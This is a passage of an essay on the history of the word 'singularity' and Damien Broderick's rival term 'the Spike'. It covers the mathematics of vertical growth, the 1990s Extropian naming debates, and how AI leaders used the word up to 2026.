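The essay proves that growth in rounds becomes vertical if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the level keeps rising past every limit. The gain per round can shrink, as long as the gains still add up without limit. The halving stages described earlier meet both conditions. So does an example that the essay takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who wrote about AI's timescale in 1985. In it, computers do all the research on faster computers. They take two years to double their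 speed the first time, one year the second time and half a year the third, and reach infinite speed by the end of year four.

Shorter rounds alone are not enough to make the curve go vertical. If the first round takes ten years, the second half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total time grows without limit. A thousand rounds take about 75 years, and there is no date by which infinitely many have finished.

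The essay argues that rounds are highly unlikely to become arbitrarily short. A successor to the most advanced chip-making method takes decades to design, and better methods for the main training run of an AI model take months. Some loops take only seconds, but they change such a small part of the system that they would probably soon run out of improvements. The essay therefore treats growth that is faster than exponential but not vertical as the normal case. It suggests that growth could speed up while AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off as an S-curve. This argument about likely limits is less certain than the theorem, but anyone who expects a literal asymptote now has to explain how the rounds could keep shrinking.

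Whether a curve becomes vertical can also depend on what the graph measures, which is awkward for a name taken from the shape of a graph. Suppose a machine's reliability improves until it makes no mistakes. Its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its success rate reaches 100%. Only the first graph has a vertical asymptote, although both describe the same machine.

People also can't tell which kind of curve they are on by measuring part of it, unless they make strong assumptions about its form, because whether growth becomes vertical depends on the curve's whole future course. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, continuing in the same pattern, would never reach a vertical asymptote, even though it looks like the approach to one. Broderick made much the same point without the mathematics in 1998, when he wrote that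 the Spike looks like a looming wall from here and "we can't see if it's swelling or jutting straight up".

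## Why "singularity" stayed and "the Spike" did not

Broderick was one of several people who tried to replace Vinge's word. At Hanson's 1998 symposium, Peter McCluskey complained that the mathematical associations of "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a square wave, a line that jumps straight from one level to another, when they should expect an S-curve. He hoped it was not too late to rename the idea and suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge liked "the transcendence" because nobody would take it to mean that something becomes infinite. He thought its greatest weakness was perhaps that people sometimes associate it with religious transformations.

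McCluskey wanted a calmer word, but "Transcension" had a serious weakness because Sandberg already used it for the version of the singularity in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable. In his own contribution, Broderick quoted Sandberg's view that this version was the most dangerous because discussion of it tends to stop, as a religious argument does when someone invokes the will of God.

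Another contributor, Alexander Chislenko, preferred "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on the observer and recedes as people approach it. He no longer expected a single event after which everything would speed up or break. More wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a superintelligent machine would still need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, so change would accelerate without a sudden break. Anyone who adopted "surge" in More's sense was therefore disagreeing with Vinge, so the word could not serve as a neutral replacement.

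People also repeatedly compared runaway technological change to a phase change, such as ice melting. The novelist David Brin wrote of a "phase shift" at the symposium, Clemmensen used "phase change" on the Extropians list, and a blog commenter proposed "technological phase change" in 2004. The comparison suits Vinge's idea well because the behaviour of ice gives no hint of how water will behave, and nothing has to become infinite. It did not replace "singularity" either, which suggests that Broderick's word failed less because of its own faults than because "singularity" was already hard to displace.

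In his answer to Broderick, Vinge quoted a sentence about a "post-Spike milieu" and agreed with its argument, but he kept writing "singularity". Seven years later, in his slides of September 2005, he was still explaining why he called the transition the "Technological Singularity".

### How "spike" changed its meaning

By May 1998, "spike" had acquired a second meaning on the list where Broderick had announced it. Clemmensen and Sandberg were debating how superintelligence would arrive, and Clemmensen called their two scenarios "spike" and "swell".

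| | Clemmensen's "spike" | Sandberg's "swell" |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | One person, or a few at most | Much of the research community, or perhaps all of society |
| How long it takes | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
| Superintelligences afterwards | One | Probably many |

They disagreed about what happens after someone finds a way to make people cleverer with computers. In the spike scenario, one such technique makes a person intelligent enough to find the next one quickly, and so on. In the swell scenario, every step still needs a laboratory full of specialists. A better interface between people and computers might help a team working on networks, but it would not turn the interface's inventors into network experts. Clemmensen admitted that the historical evidence supported the swell, since movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all amplified intelligence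 without setting off a runaway. Believers in the spike replied that past events can't be used to predict something that can happen only once.

Broderick objected the next day that he had meant "the Spike" only as a synonym for Vinge's term. He also refused to choose between the two scenarios and hoped to live long enough "for the swell to carry me up the spike". Sandberg thought Clemmensen's usage worked rather well, because the debate was about speed and self-improvement, not prediction horizons. Clemmensen apologised and said he should go back to "phase change".

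Broderick won the argument, but that probably made his word less useful. Clemmensen and Sandberg both expected a singularity of some kind, so Clemmensen had used "spike" to express a difference between their views that "singularity" could not. As a pure synonym, "spike" gave people who already knew Vinge's word no reason to switch. The distinction continued under other names. In his 1998 replies, Vinge contrasted a "hard take-off" with a "soft take-off", and those are still the usual terms for a sudden and a gradual transition.

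Publishers Weekly gave "spike" another sense in its review of the 2001 American edition. The reviewer introduced the subject as what scientists call "the singularity", then wrote that the rate of scientific change had "spiked" over the past 500 years. This spike is a long acceleration already under way, whereas Clemmensen's would be over in weeks and Broderick's lay decades ahead. General readers understood the word at once, as Broderick had intended, but each took it in its ordinary sense and applied it to whatever seemed to be rising.

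### Templeton's request for a better word

In September 2004 Broderick had a good opportunity to promote his term. Brad Templeton, who had published Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* in hypertext form, asked his blog's readers for alternatives in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004). He argued that the term was wrong for people who knew the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. He wanted a metaphor for a turn that nobody can see around until they reach it, ideally one that also conveyed accelerating change.

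Broderick wrote the third comment. He considered "the Curtain" and "the Wall", rejected them because neither conveys acceleration, and pretended to be stuck before asking, "How about... the Spike?"

Nobody answered Broderick. Later commenters proposed "tipping point", "the point of anthesis" (the opening of a flower), "The Emergence" and "defining moment". Yudkowsky, who had said in 1996 that a snappy name helps an idea spread, offered only a joke. When Templeton rejoined the discussion in January 2006, he argued about whether the singularity was unique and did not mention Broderick's suggestion.

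Ten comments over five years are a small sample, though the commenters had come to a page that asked for a new word. Templeton also wanted the word to convey both acceleration and a blind corner, and Broderick's "spike" conveys only the acceleration.

The defenders of "singularity" gave better evidence of why it lasted. Brian Atkins argued that in a hard takeoff the mathematical term would be nearly accurate, because people could look back and identify the few days in which everything changed. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Atkins and Yudkowsky had helped found in 2000, already bore the name. In 2006 a commenter called Steve, who suggested "The Emergence", warned that there might not be much time left to spread a new term and that the current one was "pretty well established". He wrote that people could learn the meaning even if most could not follow the mathematics,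 and that they needed only a pronounceable label that nobody had already taken. "Singularity" does fairly well by that test, while "spike" does badly.

### How reference works file the book

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* traces the word in this sense to a short article that Vinge published in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He had first used "technological singularity" on a panel the year before. The entry's later quotations show that the word had spread before Broderick's book appeared. It appeared in a story in the magazine *Analog* in 1989 and in a novel by Ken MacLeod in 1996. In 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was already mocking excited talk about the Singularity as the symptom of an illness.

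The next quotation comes from page 2 of *The Spike*, where Broderick predicts "a technological singularity, as it's been termed". The dictionary thus cites his book as evidence for the word he hoped to replace. This is fair, because Broderick nearly always introduced the event by Vinge's term before offering his own, so readers who learned "the Spike" from him usually learned "singularity" too.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also files *The Spike* under Vinge's term. Its entry *Singularity* lists the book as one of two book-length nonfiction treatments of the theme, along with Ray Hammond's *The World in 2030* (2007). Its entry *Broderick, Damien* calls *The Spike* a notable study of the "hypothetical technological Singularity".

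Broderick went on using both words. In the 2005 *Locus* interview, headed "Spikes and Cycles", he described what might happen "at the moment of the Spike" and ended by talking about "the Singularity". The 2002 novel he was describing, *Transcension*, has one of McCluskey's suggestions as its title. In 2012 he published an essay in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* titled "Terrible Angels: The Singularity and Science Fiction". Outside his own writing, "the Spike" stayed in use mainly among people discussing the book.

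### What word counts can show

No published count appears to compare the two terms, and a fair one would be difficult to make. A search for "singularity" also finds texts about black holes and mathematical functions. Searching for "technological singularity" removes most of those, but it misses texts that use only "the Singularity". "The Spike" has no equivalent phrase that would separate Broderick's meaning from a rise in prices or a shot in volleyball, and any increase in its use after 2020 would probably come mostly from references to the COVID-19 spike protein. A researcher would have to read a sample of texts about the future of AI and count each term by hand.

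LibraryThing's *Damien Broderick (1944–2025)* records 145 copies of *The Spike* in its members' collections, compared with 32 of Broderick's 2007 book on the paranormal. So *The Spike* found more readers than some of his other nonfiction, at least among people who catalogue their books online, but the counts don't show how many of those readers adopted the word.

### Explanations for the outcome

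Nobody has tested why "singularity" caught on and "the Spike" did not, so any explanation must be inferred from the order of events and what people said at the time. Vinge's head start probably mattered most. His word had been in print for fourteen years when the Australian edition of *The Spike* came out and for eighteen when the American one did. Extropians had derived "Singularitarian" from it by 1991. Clemmensen (1996) used it in the title of *Paths to the Singularity* that April, more than seven months before Broderick told the list about his own term.

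Being first does not by itself explain why "singularity" stayed, however. Good's "intelligence explosion" was eighteen years older, and Vinge's word still spread. The two terms could coexist because Good's named a process, while Vinge's named an event. Broderick, by his own account, gave that same event a second name, so "singularity" could replace "the Spike".

Books and institutions then introduced "singularity" to people who had never heard of the Extropians. The novelist Charles Stross published *Singularity Sky* in 2003, and Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. The Singularity Summit, an annual conference, ran from 2006 to 2012. Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X-Prize, announced Singularity University in 2009. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, the critic Neil Easterbrook had by 2011 named singularity as one of three obsessions of current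 science fiction, alongside steampunk and slipstream.

Kurzweil's choice is especially significant because he could easily have used "the Spike" instead. His website published Broderick's extracts in July 2001, under the line "But what will happen at the Spike?" Four years later, he used Vinge's term in the title of his own book.

Most of these institutions came too late to explain why "singularity" won. In 1998, two years before the Singularity Institute was founded, McCluskey already feared that it might be too late for a new name. Kurzweil and the others probably made the word famous, but they chose it because it was already established among a small circle of enthusiasts.

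The first edition's limited distribution must have held the term back, though probably not decisively. In 1998 Clemmensen told newcomers that they would have to order the book by mail from Australia, but said that this was as easy as ordering from Amazon and that the weak Australian dollar, then worth about 63 US cents, helped offset the delivery charge. The book may well have been popular in Australia, since a promotional biography on BingeBooks calls it a popular-science best seller there. But the people who might have spread a new term were mostly reading American and British books, and they waited four years for a local edition. The word still did not catch on after a major New York publisher released that edition. Publishers Weekly thought the book might bring the debate to a more mainstream audience but warned that its vocabulary might be too specialised for the average reader, for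 whom Broderick had shortened the name.

The many everyday meanings of "spike" may also have held it back. Clemmensen and the Publishers Weekly reviewer both slid into ordinary senses of the word, and people usually expect a spike on a chart to come down again. Everyday words can become technical names, though, as "Big Bang" did. It is as plain as "Spike" and about as misleading, and cosmologists have used it for decades. The difference may be that "Big Bang" had no established rival to replace. Broderick counted it as a fault that "singularity" meant little to most people, but this was also an advantage, because they had few other meanings to confuse it with.

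### Usage since 2024

When Vinge died in March 2024, several tributes treated his word as common property. The economics writer Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* that the technological singularity is what "we now simply call The Singularity". Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI 'Singularity,' has died* quotes the novelist John Scalzi as saying that the idea had become so widespread that it no longer felt as though anyone had invented it. The obituary mentions neither Broderick nor "the Spike". Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) credits Vinge's 1993 paper with introducing the concept, although he had published it in *Omni* ten years earlier.

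Broderick died in April 2025. In Black Gate's *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* (2025), the critic Rich Horton named *The Spike* among Broderick's most notable science books but did not mention that Broderick meant the title as a new term. Horton did credit him with coining "virtual reality", which Broderick seems to have introduced in his 1982 novel *The Judas Mandala*.

Leaders of AI companies now use "singularity" without explaining it. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted the six-word message "near the singularity; unclear which side". That June he argued in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" that humanity was already past the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. In July 2026 he said "we are now in the singularity", and Elon Musk made a similar claim that month. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International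 Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity had begun that year. Current uses of "the Spike" for the same event are hard to find.

Vinge's black-hole image has been useful to these speakers because it has a boundary, which a smooth curve on a graph lacks. People can ask which side of the boundary they are on, as Altman did.

Yet Altman describes something closer to a curve than a boundary. He said in 2026 that the transition was part of one "crazy exponential", with no single decisive tipping point. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also evoked a slope when he placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". People thus still use Broderick's picture of the change, but they now call it by Vinge's word.
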